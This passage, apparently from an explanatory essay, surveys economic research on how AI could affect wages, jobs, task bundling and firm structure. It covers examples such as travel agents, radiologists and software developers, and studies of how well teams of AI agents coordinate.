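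This threat seems more immediate than Barnett's. It needs no physical limit, only a higher return on machines that work alone.

### Will there always be something AI can't do?

The premise of all these arguments is that AI can do every task. If people kept even a small set of tasks that the economy couldn't grow without, their wages could rise indefinitely.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do the tasks below a threshold that rises over time, and the rest still need people. Some tasks will always need people if there is no limit to how much compute a task can require. But if the brain's finite capacity limits how demanding human tasks can be, machines will eventually be able to do them all.

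In their business-as-usual simulation, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by roughly 2% a year. If automation is complete after 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse, while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

Wages fall before machines can do every task. While there is enough human-only work to occupy everyone, all workers can earn a premium. Once there is too little, the surplus workers have to compete directly with machines, which lowers the pay of the rest. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages keep rising until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as that share approaches 91%.

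In Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then start to rise around year nine, after investors have built enough machines to make human labour scarce again. But when the model includes a fixed resource such as minerals, wages eventually fall even if some tasks always remain for people.

The simulations are a poor guide to how far wages would fall. Trammell points out that Korinek and Suh had to choose which features of today's economy to hold constant as machines become perfect substitutes for people, and that an equally reasonable choice could give a very different wage.

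### New tasks

Past automation didn't leave people without work, partly because new tasks kept appearing. Digital media marketing, one of Smith's examples, wasn't a job in 1950. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a 2018 model around this process. In their model, machines take over old tasks while new ones arise in which people have the advantage.

Korinek and Suh reply that such tasks are only new combinations of older ones. Writing prompts for AI became a job very recently, but people have long been able to decide what they want, write a request, read the answer and judge whether to try again. An AI that can do each of these steps can do the new job as soon as it appears, unless it has trouble combining them. That difficulty is one reason AI that does well on separate tasks can fail at a whole job.

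New tasks therefore protect workers as long as people learn them faster than AI does. For most of history people had no competition in learning new tasks, since a machine built for one task couldn't learn another. As Korinek says in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, no economic law requires technology to create jobs.

### Weak links

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to expect a long wait before AI does everything that matters. He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He notes that we each have about 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people did in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but output is still limited by how quickly someone can decide which matrix to invert.

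If a project takes ten hours and AI does nine of them instantly, the project still takes an hour. Output can therefore rise at most tenfold, and whoever does the remaining hour of work becomes very valuable. People in that position easily pass the withdrawal test, because the project can't be finished without them.

The weak-link argument is about how long the transition takes. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Every weak link that people hold is therefore a good target for automation, especially if it pays a high wage. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's forecasts put output only 4% higher by 2040, and that any explosion in growth might not be detectable until after 2100.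 Those forecasts come from a model fitted to past automation, so they may be much too slow if AI agents learn new kinds of work faster than earlier machines did.

Compute could also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that yearly improvements in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% by 2018. They cite a computer vision study that found people would remain cheaper than AI for decades at some tasks AI can already do, even if automation costs halved every year. A slowdown would keep people in paid work longer, but it wouldn't change the level wages finally reach if compute eventually became abundant.

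### AI that is strong at some things and weak at others

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) examines how pay changes as AI improves at what it already does well and at what it does badly. In the model, every problem has two parts. AI is better than people at one part and worse at the other, and there are more than enough machines. A machine tries each problem first, and a person helps if it fails. The person's pay is proportional to how often that help leads to a solution.

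Suppose AI can handle the technical part of 80% of problems and the commercial part of 40%. A human adviser can handle the technical part of 20% and the commercial part of 90%. If the two parts are independent, AI solves 32 problems in 100 by itself and brings the other 68 to the adviser. Together they solve 40 of those, so her help works 59% of the time.

If AI improves from 80% to 90% at the technical part, it brings her 64 problems and together they solve 45. Her help works 70% of the time, and her pay rises. If AI instead improves from 40% to 70% at the commercial part, it brings her 44 problems and together they solve 16. Her help then works 36% of the time, and her pay falls.

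This assumes that the adviser and the AI can combine partial solutions, with the AI supplying the technical half and the adviser the commercial half. If the adviser can only take over whole problems, she can rarely help, because she is weak at the technical part. She may do better by working on problems herself and asking the AI when she gets stuck. Ide and Talamàs show that progress in AI's weak area can then raise her pay, provided AI is far enough ahead in its strong area. They say that existing studies of people working with AI don't usually distinguish these two kinds of teamwork, so we can't yet tell from the evidence which effect to expect.

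When partial solutions can be combined and people are good enough at their strong part, wages are highest if AI is perfect at one part of a problem and useless at the other. That AI would solve no problems alone, so people would be well paid and indispensable. Once AI can solve some problems alone, output no longer depends entirely on people. In this model, people's total wages equal the output the economy would lose if they all left.

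### Being employable and being needed

Comparative advantage supports only the claim that people will remain employable, meaning that somebody gains by hiring them at a wage they will accept. Even that holds only if the wage is enough to live on or they have other income.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can employ both people and AI, and finds that even a minimal form of AGI can lower wages without reducing employment. Wages can fall because AI increases the supply of what people produce, which lowers its price, but people stay employed because they still have skills worth paying for.

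People can stay employable while being needed less and less, as the withdrawal test shows for the ten workers in the earlier example. If they all leave and compute grows by 10% a year, the loss depends on how much compute there is at the start. With 100 units, output falls by a third and takes more than four years to recover. With 10,000 units, it falls by 0.5% and recovers in under three weeks. Before leaving, the workers have the same jobs and earn the same $50,000 in both cases.

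## Do the costs of splitting up a job keep people in it?

Passing work between a person and AI takes time and loses information, which can keep people in a job while AI is good at only some of its tasks. But once AI can do most of the job, these handovers become a reason to replace the person, because the cheapest way to avoid them may be to give AI the rest as well.

### Why employers combine tasks into jobs

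A university pays a professor at a professor's rate even while he wipes the board. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, use this example to explain why employers don't give every task to the cheapest person who can do it. In their model, the cost of a job is

wage × (time spent on the tasks + time spent handing work over)

and the wage rises with every skill the job requires. Splitting the job means paying for fewer skills at a time, but it adds a handover. Suppose the professor earns $60 an hour and takes five minutes to wipe the board, which costs $5. A cleaner on $15 an hour would do it for $1.25. If the professor needs ten minutes to find the cleaner and wait, the university spends $10 to save $3.75.

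Work is harder to hand over at some points than at others. A finished design is easy to pass on, but someone who takes over a half-finished one has to work out what the last person was thinking. This difficulty limits how far people specialise. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports an example from Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics, who imagines a historian specialising in 13 May 1775. She would lose more by having to coordinate with the specialists in 12 May and 14 May than she would gain in depth.

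Garicano gives further reasons to keep a job's tasks together in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Doing one task can make a worker better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. Customers are also unpredictable, so a call about a simple bug can turn out to be about something much harder. At a Chinese customer service firm that had used a specialised AI model for two years, a senior manager said that separating the routine parts of calls from the delicate ones would mean switching between AI and people too often. Keeping tasks together also makes it clearer who is to blame when something goes wrong.

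Another reason is that one badly done task can spoil all the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a worker's output is the quality of every task multiplied together:

Y = (a · h/n)^n

Here h is the worker's hours, n is the number of tasks and a is the quality that an hour of work produces. With 40 hours, four tasks and a = 1, each task gets ten hours and output is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. Suppose a machine takes over one task but does it half as well, at a quality of 5. The worker can now spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three, and output rises to about 11,850. Automating part of a job can therefore make the worker more valuable, which usually raises the wage.

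The costs of splitting up a job protect people less when the job has few tasks. Imas compares a management consultant, who has seven or eight distinct tasks, with a long-haul truck driver, who mostly drives. An employer that automates one of the consultant's tasks still has to pay a consultant, but one that automates driving saves the driver's whole wage. For the same reason, an employer has the most to gain from automating the last remaining task in any job.

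### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. AI can assist a worker who still does the whole job, or it can do that task alone and leave the worker with the other. Which happens depends on how good AI is and how much it costs to separate the tasks.

When separating a job's tasks costs little, the job is a weak bundle. AI takes over one task, and the worker keeps a narrower job. The effect on employment then depends on how many more customers lower prices attract. Suppose each task used to take half of a worker's time, so that each worker can now serve twice as many customers. If the number of customers rises by 20%, the employer needs 60 workers for every 100 it had before. If it more than doubles, the employer needs more than 100. The model therefore predicts job losses only when demand is inelastic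 enough, meaning that lower prices attract too few customers to make up for the time saved. Workers also keep a smaller share of the revenue, because they now supply only part of the service.

A job is a strong bundle when its tasks are expensive to separate. AI makes the worker better at the job, but the worker still sells the whole service and keeps more of the revenue. This protects the worker's role in the service, but the service may still need fewer workers. Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten in total, the firm will fire nine of them.

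Strong bundles can also become weak. In a July talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano said the real threat to workers is unbundling. If coordination gets cheaper, AI can take one task after another until only "shells of jobs" remain. More people can do what is left, so pay falls. Coy adds that coordinating with an AI collaborator is already nearly free. Messiness alone doesn't protect a job either. A receptionist gets a different request from every visitor but may still lose the job to a kiosk, because few of the requests are difficult.

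### Travel agents

Travel agents are Garicano's main example of a weak bundle. Searching for flights, comparing hotel prices and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of the job, and customers now do much of this online. US employment of travel agents is more than 60% below its dot-com peak, according to Silicon Continent. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano concludes that the remaining agents earn more because machines took the weak part of the job and left them the strong part.

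The average could also have risen without anyone getting a raise. Suppose an agency had six booking clerks earning 79% of the private-sector average and four trip planners earning 99%. Pay at the agency would average 87% of the private-sector figure. If all six clerks lost their jobs, employment would fall by 60% and the agency's average would rise to 99%, even though the planners earned the same as before. The real figures probably reflect both the loss of lower-paid agents and higher pay for those who remained, since some agents did start charging planning fees and selling more luxurious trips.

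In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) simulate the effects of language models on US workers and find the same problem. Average pay rises in the most exposed occupations, but largely because different people end up in them. Office workers who were especially good at processing information leave and take large pay cuts. Those who are better with customers stay and earn more, and the biggest gains go to newcomers whose weakness at the automated tasks had kept them out.

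### Radiologists

Radiology is the standard example of a strong bundle. Ten years after Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, the average radiologist's salary in the United States had reached $571,000, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (Synthesis Health, 2026) reports that hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them.

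Radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarises a 2025 article in the magazine Works in Progress. They spend much of the rest on patients, teaching and administration. If AI did all of the reading and the other work stayed the same, a hospital would need 64 radiologists for every 100 it employs now. It would need all 100 again if the number of scans rose by 56% and the other work rose with it. Keeping these tasks in one job means that hospitals still need radiologists, but how many they need depends on demand for scans.

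A shortage of training places also helps explain the high salaries. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, says that the number of places has been relatively flat for 30 years. ACR, the American College of Radiology, cites a federal projection that the supply of radiologists will still meet only 90% of demand in 2038. A shortage like this would raise pay even if the bundle were weak. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues more broadly that radiology is a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere.

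AI has not fully mastered even the reading. Slashdot reports that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when moved to a different hospital.

### How the boundaries of jobs move

Employers can also rearrange tasks into new jobs. In Gans (2026), *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Adding easier tasks to the job wastes an expert's expensive time, but anyone else who takes them on has to reconstruct the earlier work. Employers weigh these two costs when they decide which tasks belong in each job.

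AI can move the boundaries between jobs without automating any tasks. For example, if it gives a lawyer a good summary of a colleague's case, the lawyer can take over part of the case with less effort. When a machine does automate a task, the effect on the job depends on what the machine needs to operate. If it has standard inputs and outputs, the job around it tends to be split up, but if it needs the worker's knowledge of the case, that worker's job can become wider.

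A strong bundle can therefore protect one worker while harming another. A senior lawyer who knows a case well might draft documents with AI instead of explaining the case to a junior. The senior's job then grows and the junior's disappears. Garicano raises a related problem in William Blair's interview *The Work AI Cannot Reach*. Junior staff used to do menial work in exchange for training, and that work is losing its value. Firms that stop hiring juniors may lack experienced people in eight or ten years.

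The effect of automation on a job also depends on how much expertise the automated tasks required. Serôdio explains in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that removing the easy tasks from an occupation raises wages but reduces employment, while removing the expert tasks does the opposite. Travel agents fit the first pattern. In David Autor and Neil Thompson's model, this happens because experts can compete for jobs that need less expertise, but other workers can't compete for the experts' jobs. Removing the easy tasks therefore leaves a job that fewer people can do, while removing the expert tasks opens it to many more.

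Freelance work offers some early evidence of new bundles. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients ask freelancers to do. Postings for content writing, which is common in ChatGPT, fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork postings overall. Postings for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the marketplace as a whole.

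Projects that involved AI included slightly more tasks and combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other projects in the same category and month. The higher budgets may pay for more work, so freelancers didn't necessarily earn 52% more per hour. The postings show only what clients wanted. Both companies also have a commercial interest in finding that people and AI work well together.

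### How handovers can push people out

The time it takes to hand work between a person and AI can either protect the person's job or end it. Suppose a job has three steps that each take a person ten minutes. Each time work passes between the person and AI, the person spends six minutes explaining it or catching up.

If AI can do only the middle step, giving it that step leaves the person with 20 minutes of work on the other two steps and 12 minutes on the two handovers, a total of 32 minutes. The person would finish sooner by doing the whole job.

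Now suppose that AI does the outer steps perfectly but makes mistakes in the middle one. A person can do the middle step by hand in ten minutes, while correcting AI's version takes an average of 14. But if the person does only that step, the work changes hands twice, which brings the total to 22 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the person corrects the result, the work changes hands once and the total is 20 minutes. The employer therefore saves two minutes by giving all three steps to AI, even though the person is better at the middle one.

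| Who does the steps | Person's time with six-minute handovers | Person's time with two-minute handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Person does all three | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| AI does only the middle step | 32 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Person does only the middle step | 22 minutes | 14 minutes |
| AI does all three, person corrects mistakes | 20 minutes | 16 minutes |

Shorter handovers reverse both results. If handovers take two minutes, the employer would give AI the middle step when that is the only one AI can do, but would leave it with the person when AI does the outer steps well and makes mistakes in the middle one. Garicano's warning about falling coordination costs therefore applies to people whose jobs hold together because splitting them takes too much time. The same fall can help someone whose remaining task sits between tasks that AI does well.

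Demirer, Horton and colleagues derive a similar result from the cost of checking. When AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, a person checks only the final output. If the check fails, AI tries the whole chain again. Their example has these three steps, with times in minutes:

| Step | Time to do it by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
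| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI should do the last. The middle step takes 6 minutes by hand, while checking AI's attempts until one succeeds takes an average of 3.5/0.3, or 11.7 minutes. The last step takes an average of 4/0.9, or 4.4 minutes, with AI, which brings the total for all three steps to 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps in a chain, it succeeds 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%, of the time, so a person makes an average of 3.9 checks of 4 minutes each, which takes 15.6 minutes. The chain takes less than half as long, even though AI usually fails at the middle step, because nobody has to do or check the slow first step.

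Comparative advantage is therefore a poor guide to which tasks people will keep when the tasks depend on one another. However, the example assumes that a quick look at the final output catches every mistake. In Epoch AI's test, a wrong setting led GPT-6 Astra to a convincing but false finding. A mistake like that could easily pass a final check, so employers have a reason to keep people in the middle of some chains of tasks.

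Demirer, Horton and colleagues also looked for chains in real work. They combined data on how people use Anthropic's Claude with ratings of what AI can do, and put the steps of each job in order. The steps that AI did came in unbroken runs far more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did. When the steps that suited AI were scattered through a job, people used AI for fewer of them. This fits the theory, but there could be other explanations. For example, a firm with good digital records might find it easier to use AI for several neighbouring steps.

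Chains can also make automation sudden. In a two-step version of the example, the employer uses no AI until its quality passes 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, then uses it for the easy step alone. At about 0.92, the employer gives AI both steps at once. Between those two levels, AI improves but the person's tasks don't change. Employment in a job like this could look secure until shortly before it fell. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that a worker's contribution may become more valuable even as the firm comes closer to not needing it.

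### Writing code and releasing software

Software development is a good place to see whether the steps people still do slow down the rest of a job, because AI already does much of the coding. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

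The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. Their commits (recorded sets of changes) rose by 180%, but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. This means that extra code is a poor replacement for the work of reviewing it and turning it into a product. In their model, if code became unlimited and people at the next stage worked exactly as before, output there would be multiplied by at most

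(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity and θ (theta) is the percentage by which output rises when there is 1% more code. If θ were 0.5, the limit would be 1.26. Even infinite code would then raise output by only 26%.

That limit applies only while people do the next stage, and each generation of tools has taken over more stages. Autocomplete helps write code, while agents that work alone also produce commits and pull requests, which are proposed changes for other developers to review. As the study describes the tools, AI does not yet help assemble projects or prepare releases. The bottleneck seems to come mostly from what today's tools do and how teams use them. It would ease if AI wrote code that needed less review or took on later stages itself. Parts of it could last longer if firms keep requiring a person to approve each release.

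Customers may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps has risen in most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people need time to find them. People's limited attention may hold back the software industry for a long time, but that wouldn't give developers more work.

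### Would AI have to replace firms as well?

Serôdio argues that AI can't end wage labour just by doing every task more cheaply, because it would also have to solve the problems that led firms to employ people. In early industrial England, merchants gave wool to weavers who worked at home, and paid them by the piece. A merchant could set a price per yard, but a contract couldn't easily cover how to judge the fibre, set up a new machine or train a beginner. Factories brought workers and supervisors together so that they could settle these questions as they came up.

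In his view, a wage solves the same problem today. The worker accepts a fixed payment and agrees to take direction on work that nobody can fully describe in advance, while the firm takes the risk that the work won't pay off. Better AI could write more complete contracts, but they would still leave things out, because workers know things about their own effort and intentions that the firm doesn't. Each side would therefore still have to trust the other to some extent.

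This explains well why firms employ people instead of buying each task from a contractor, but it is a weaker reason to expect firms to keep using people at all. A firm that replaces a worker with software it controls no longer has to worry about how hard that worker is trying. It may have to worry about whether the software does what it should, but a wage wouldn't solve that problem. Serôdio accepts that automation still happens once AI can do every task in a job more cheaply.

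His argument is stronger as a reason to expect slow change. Electrification took 40 years to show up in productivity because factories had to be redesigned around it, and the factory system took half a century to replace cottage weaving. An existing firm replacing its staff with AI would have to reorganise its jobs, reporting lines and much of its employees' unwritten knowledge. A new firm could avoid much of this by using AI agents from the start, if the agents could coordinate with one another.

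## Can AI agents coordinate well enough to run firms without people?

A new firm staffed only by AI agents would avoid handovers between people and machines, but its agents would have to coordinate with one another. By late 2026 they could do this only partly. Groups of agents finished some work faster than a single agent, but each extra agent added less than the one before, and groups overlooked problems that one agent would have fixed. Researchers have already reduced both weaknesses through training and better organisation, without adding human workers, so poor coordination among agents gives people only weak long-term protection against being replaced.

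### Why firms exist

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy each task they need done separately on the market. He answered that using a market is costly, because buyers have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that sellers keep to them. A firm avoids much of this by hiring people and telling them what to do.

One giant firm doesn't employ everyone because coordination inside a firm is costly too, and the cost grows with the firm. Suppose a bakery would spend $4 per delivery on finding a courier and agreeing terms, but only $3 per delivery on managing its own driver. If couriers and drivers charge the same, the bakery will employ a driver. As it grows and its managers get busier, managing one more driver becomes more expensive. Once that cost passes $4 per delivery, the bakery will buy any further deliveries from outside.

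AI agents could lower the costs of coordinating work inside a firm and of dealing with other firms. If agents coordinate well inside a firm, firms without people could grow large. Small firms could also buy much of what they now do themselves if agents make dealing with other firms cheap. Either way, the managers, buyers and recruiters who do this coordinating today would have less to do.

### Competence and coordination

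*Organizing Intelligence*, by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, bases its model of firms on two abilities of their workers, human or AI. Competence is skill at the tasks, and it determines how much each worker produces in a firm of a given size. How output per worker changes as the firm grows depends on coordination, or skill at working together.

In the main example, firms need both coding and writing. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers the reverse. If a firm's members average a for coding and b for writing, its competence is

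L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

This kind of average stays close to the weaker score, so a coder alone has a competence of 1.8. An AI that scores 4 in both coding and writing has a competence of 4, more than twice that of any person. But a team of people with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, which gives it a competence of 5. A team of AI copies still has a competence of 4, because the copies all have the same strengths and weaknesses. So if people and AI coordinate equally well, the team of people beats an equally large team of AI copies.

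The human team keeps this advantage only because the model has just one kind of AI. If a firm could combine an AI system that excels at coding with another that excels at writing, it could build the same sort of team without people.

Coordination matters because it affects how well a firm can use more workers:

output per worker = L · e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) · (1 + m)^(y − 1)

where m is the number of workers, counting both people and AI copies, and y is their average coordination score. The middle part is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. When y is below 1, the last part shrinks as the firm grows, because everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per worker is highest at a size of

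m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

| Coordination score (y) | Best size (m*) | Output per worker at that size, relative to y = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 0.96 | 42.75 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 2.0 |

The formula for the best firm size does not include competence, so AI that gets better at its tasks makes firms more productive but not larger. But raising the coordination score from 0.75 to 0.99 increases the best size 29-fold, while only doubling output per worker.

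As the score approaches 1, the best firm size grows without limit. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, so in the model a single AI firm ends up supplying almost all of any large enough market. Its advantage may build slowly, though. With a score of 1.05, growing from a thousand copies to a million raises output per copy by only about 40%. *Organizing Intelligence* argues that regulation, limited capacity and competition among AI providers would probably prevent such a firm in practice.

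Human organisations score below 1 because people have limited attention and memory, lose information when they hand work over, and have careers and interests of their own. Copies of one AI model might escape these limits because they can share a goal and pass on a complete record of their work. They could conceivably score above 1, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### Wages and jobs in the model

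The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are poor at coding and writing but score 0.97 for coordination. Firms can sell in a large market, where buyers take any amount at a steady price, or in a small one, where demand is soon met. One AI copy costs 1 to run, and wages are measured in the same unit. People who don't work get the equivalent of 0.25.

| | AI's score for each task | AI's coordination | Coder's or writer's wage | Coordinator's wage | People employed, of 14 |
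|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

Supercompetent AI is better than everyone at both tasks but coordinates only as well as the average person. Its firms work best with about seven copies, and coordinators earn more than coders and writers because they make very capable machines more productive. Supercooperative AI has only average skills but coordinates extremely well, so a single giant AI firm takes over the large market and about half of the coordinators' work disappears. Superintelligence has both strengths and leaves the coordinators with no work. The example covers AI that has only just reached this level, not what happens to jobs if it keeps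 improving.

Nearly everyone keeps a job because of comparative advantage, but a coder's wage falls by up to 94% relative to the cost of compute. The firms' products also get cheaper, by about 90% with supercompetent AI, so a coder can still buy about as many of them as before. But she can afford far less of anything that AI hasn't made cheaper, which in the real world might include housing.

People are not indispensable in any of these cases. AI can supply as much as buyers in the large market want, so output there would hardly fall if all fourteen people stopped working.

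The numbers illustrate how a model works and are not forecasts. Imas, Koh and Legg made up the skill scores and prices, and they call their formula for output per worker "a little 'ad hoc'".

### Gradual and sudden displacement

AI can replace people one at a time inside a firm, or it can put the firms that employ them out of business. *Organizing Intelligence* illustrates both with the same coders and writers, but raises the value of not working from 0.25 in one example to 1 in the other.

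In one case, people and AI work together in a single firm. The AI's coordination score stays at 0.96 while its task scores rise from 3 to 3.4. The number of coders and writers falls smoothly from 4.6 to 2.4, then reaches zero when the AI's task scores are about 3.3.

In the other case, the AI's task scores stay at 4 while its coordination score rises from 0.80. By the time that score nears 0.85, all twelve coders and writers work in firms without AI. At 0.85, firms with only AI become cheaper, every human firm closes, and all twelve lose their jobs. Their wages fall only from 1.14 to 1 beforehand, so they have little warning.

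The AI firms that replace human firms have only about 11 copies each. Agents could therefore displace people suddenly, long before they coordinated well enough to run a giant company. They would only need to do the same work more cheaply than a human firm.

Displacement would probably be less abrupt in reality than in the example, where all the human firms have the same costs and sell the same thing. Some real firms have loyal customers or unusually good staff and could survive longer. But steady employment at existing firms would be poor evidence that jobs are safe if the main threat came from new firms.

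### Cheaper dealings between firms

AI could also lower the cost of buying from other firms. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that agents could do much of the searching, bargaining and contracting at very low cost. An agent could ask many suppliers for quotes, negotiate with each, arrange the purchase and check that the supplier delivers. People often settle quickly because their time is valuable, but an agent needs only compute, so it could start negotiating next summer's rentals in January and keep many talks going at once.

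Lower coordination costs would change which tasks a firm does itself. A bakery might employ a driver because managing one costs $3 per delivery, while arranging an outside delivery costs $4. If agents cut the outside cost to 50 cents, the bakery would stop employing a driver. But if they also cut the management cost to 20 cents, it would keep the driver. Agents could therefore make firms smaller or larger, depending on which cost ends up lower.

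Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to create new costs:

- **Congestion.** When applying for a job or bidding for a contract costs almost nothing, employers and buyers get far more applications than they can easily assess.
- **Hidden prices.** Sellers may make their prices harder to compare. The internet also made searching cheaper, yet sellers still charge different prices for similar goods.
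- **Fake identities.** One person could use agents to pose as many buyers or sellers.
- **Control by platforms.** A marketplace could restrict outside agents and offer its own, which might steer customers towards the deals that suit the marketplace. If a few companies control the best models, customers will also have less choice of agent.
- **Unclear liability.** If an agent makes a bad deal, the loss could fall on its user, on the firm that supplied it or on the developer of the underlying model.

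Most of the remedies wouldn't need much human work. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge automated visitors for each page they read. Some systems would require proof that a real, unique person is behind an agent, which would make people necessary to the transaction, but only for their identity. Someone could scan an iris once and leave the rest to an agent, so the requirement wouldn't preserve jobs in purchasing.

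Shahidi and colleagues make an argument about where agents could lead, but they leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. That effect depends partly on how well agents work together.

### How agent teams perform as they grow

Agent teams coordinated badly in 2025. They failed on 41–87% of the tasks in one set of tests, and adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%, according to studies that *Organizing Intelligence* summarises. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that the efficiency of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell from 95% to 30% when a group grew from 10 agents to 20. These results are now mostly out of date, because newer models have replaced those tested and some developers train agents to work in groups.

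More recent studies still find that large teams waste effort. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents at first made each one more efficient, but larger groups ran into coordination overhead and diminishing returns. Output per worker in the model follows a similar pattern, rising and then falling.

*Organizing Intelligence* reports a September 2026 estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling a team would raise its output by 39–60%. If we use these powers as coordination scores in the model, the best size is only about two to four agents. But Ord's estimate doesn't count the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason to use a team.

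Communication accounts for part of the waste. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that in programming teams without a leader, the number of messages grew roughly with the square of the team's size. In a team of two, each agent sent the other about three messages, for a total of about 6. In a team of eight, each agent sent an average of 1.27 messages to each of the others, for a total of about 71.

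Letting agents share everything they know, even as perfect copies, doesn't remove the problem, because each agent can only read so much. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) points out that a shared record grows with the group until it no longer fits in an agent's working memory. If the agents share files instead, each has to search a growing collection without knowing which files are good.

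Agents can also make the same mistakes as each other. If ten copies of a model share a blind spot, asking all ten is little better than asking one. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence.

### Training agents to work together

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as a small company. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. The agents share files and a message board, and training rewards each of them for the group's result, without estimating individual contributions.

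The agents spent 12% of their working time on coordination with one specialist and 30% with eight. If everyone had needed to talk to everyone else, the share would have grown in proportion to the number of colleagues and reached 96%. The agents avoided this by forming a hierarchy. In software projects, the share of hires with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11% during training. Specialists read their lead engineer's work record 15 times as often as other colleagues' records, and the chief executive also relied on the lead's record to follow the team's progress.

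Larger teams still produced less per member. The amount of code grew as the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. For open-ended projects the power was 0.66, so eight wrote about 3.9 times as much. Lines of code are a crude measure of output, and Zarov and colleagues caution that leaving the chief executive out of the count may exaggerate the losses.

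Training made a large difference to whether a model did better as an organisation than as a single agent. The trained model did better as an organisation on 12 of 16 benchmarks. It gained most on work that divides easily, such as research, and nothing on coding. Two other models did worse as organisations on 12 of the 16, perhaps partly because they hadn't learned to use the system.

The organisation's main advantage was speed. A single agent that wrote as much text as the whole organisation got similar scores on average but took about three times as long. Teams of agents could therefore be valuable when a client is in a hurry, even if they add little to the quality of the work.

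An inefficient team of agents may still be cheap enough to replace people. Suppose one agent does a day of a person's work for $20, while eight agents cost $160 and produce 2.3 times as much as one. The team then costs about $70 for each day of a person's work. That is far less than paying a person $300 a day, if the work is equally good.

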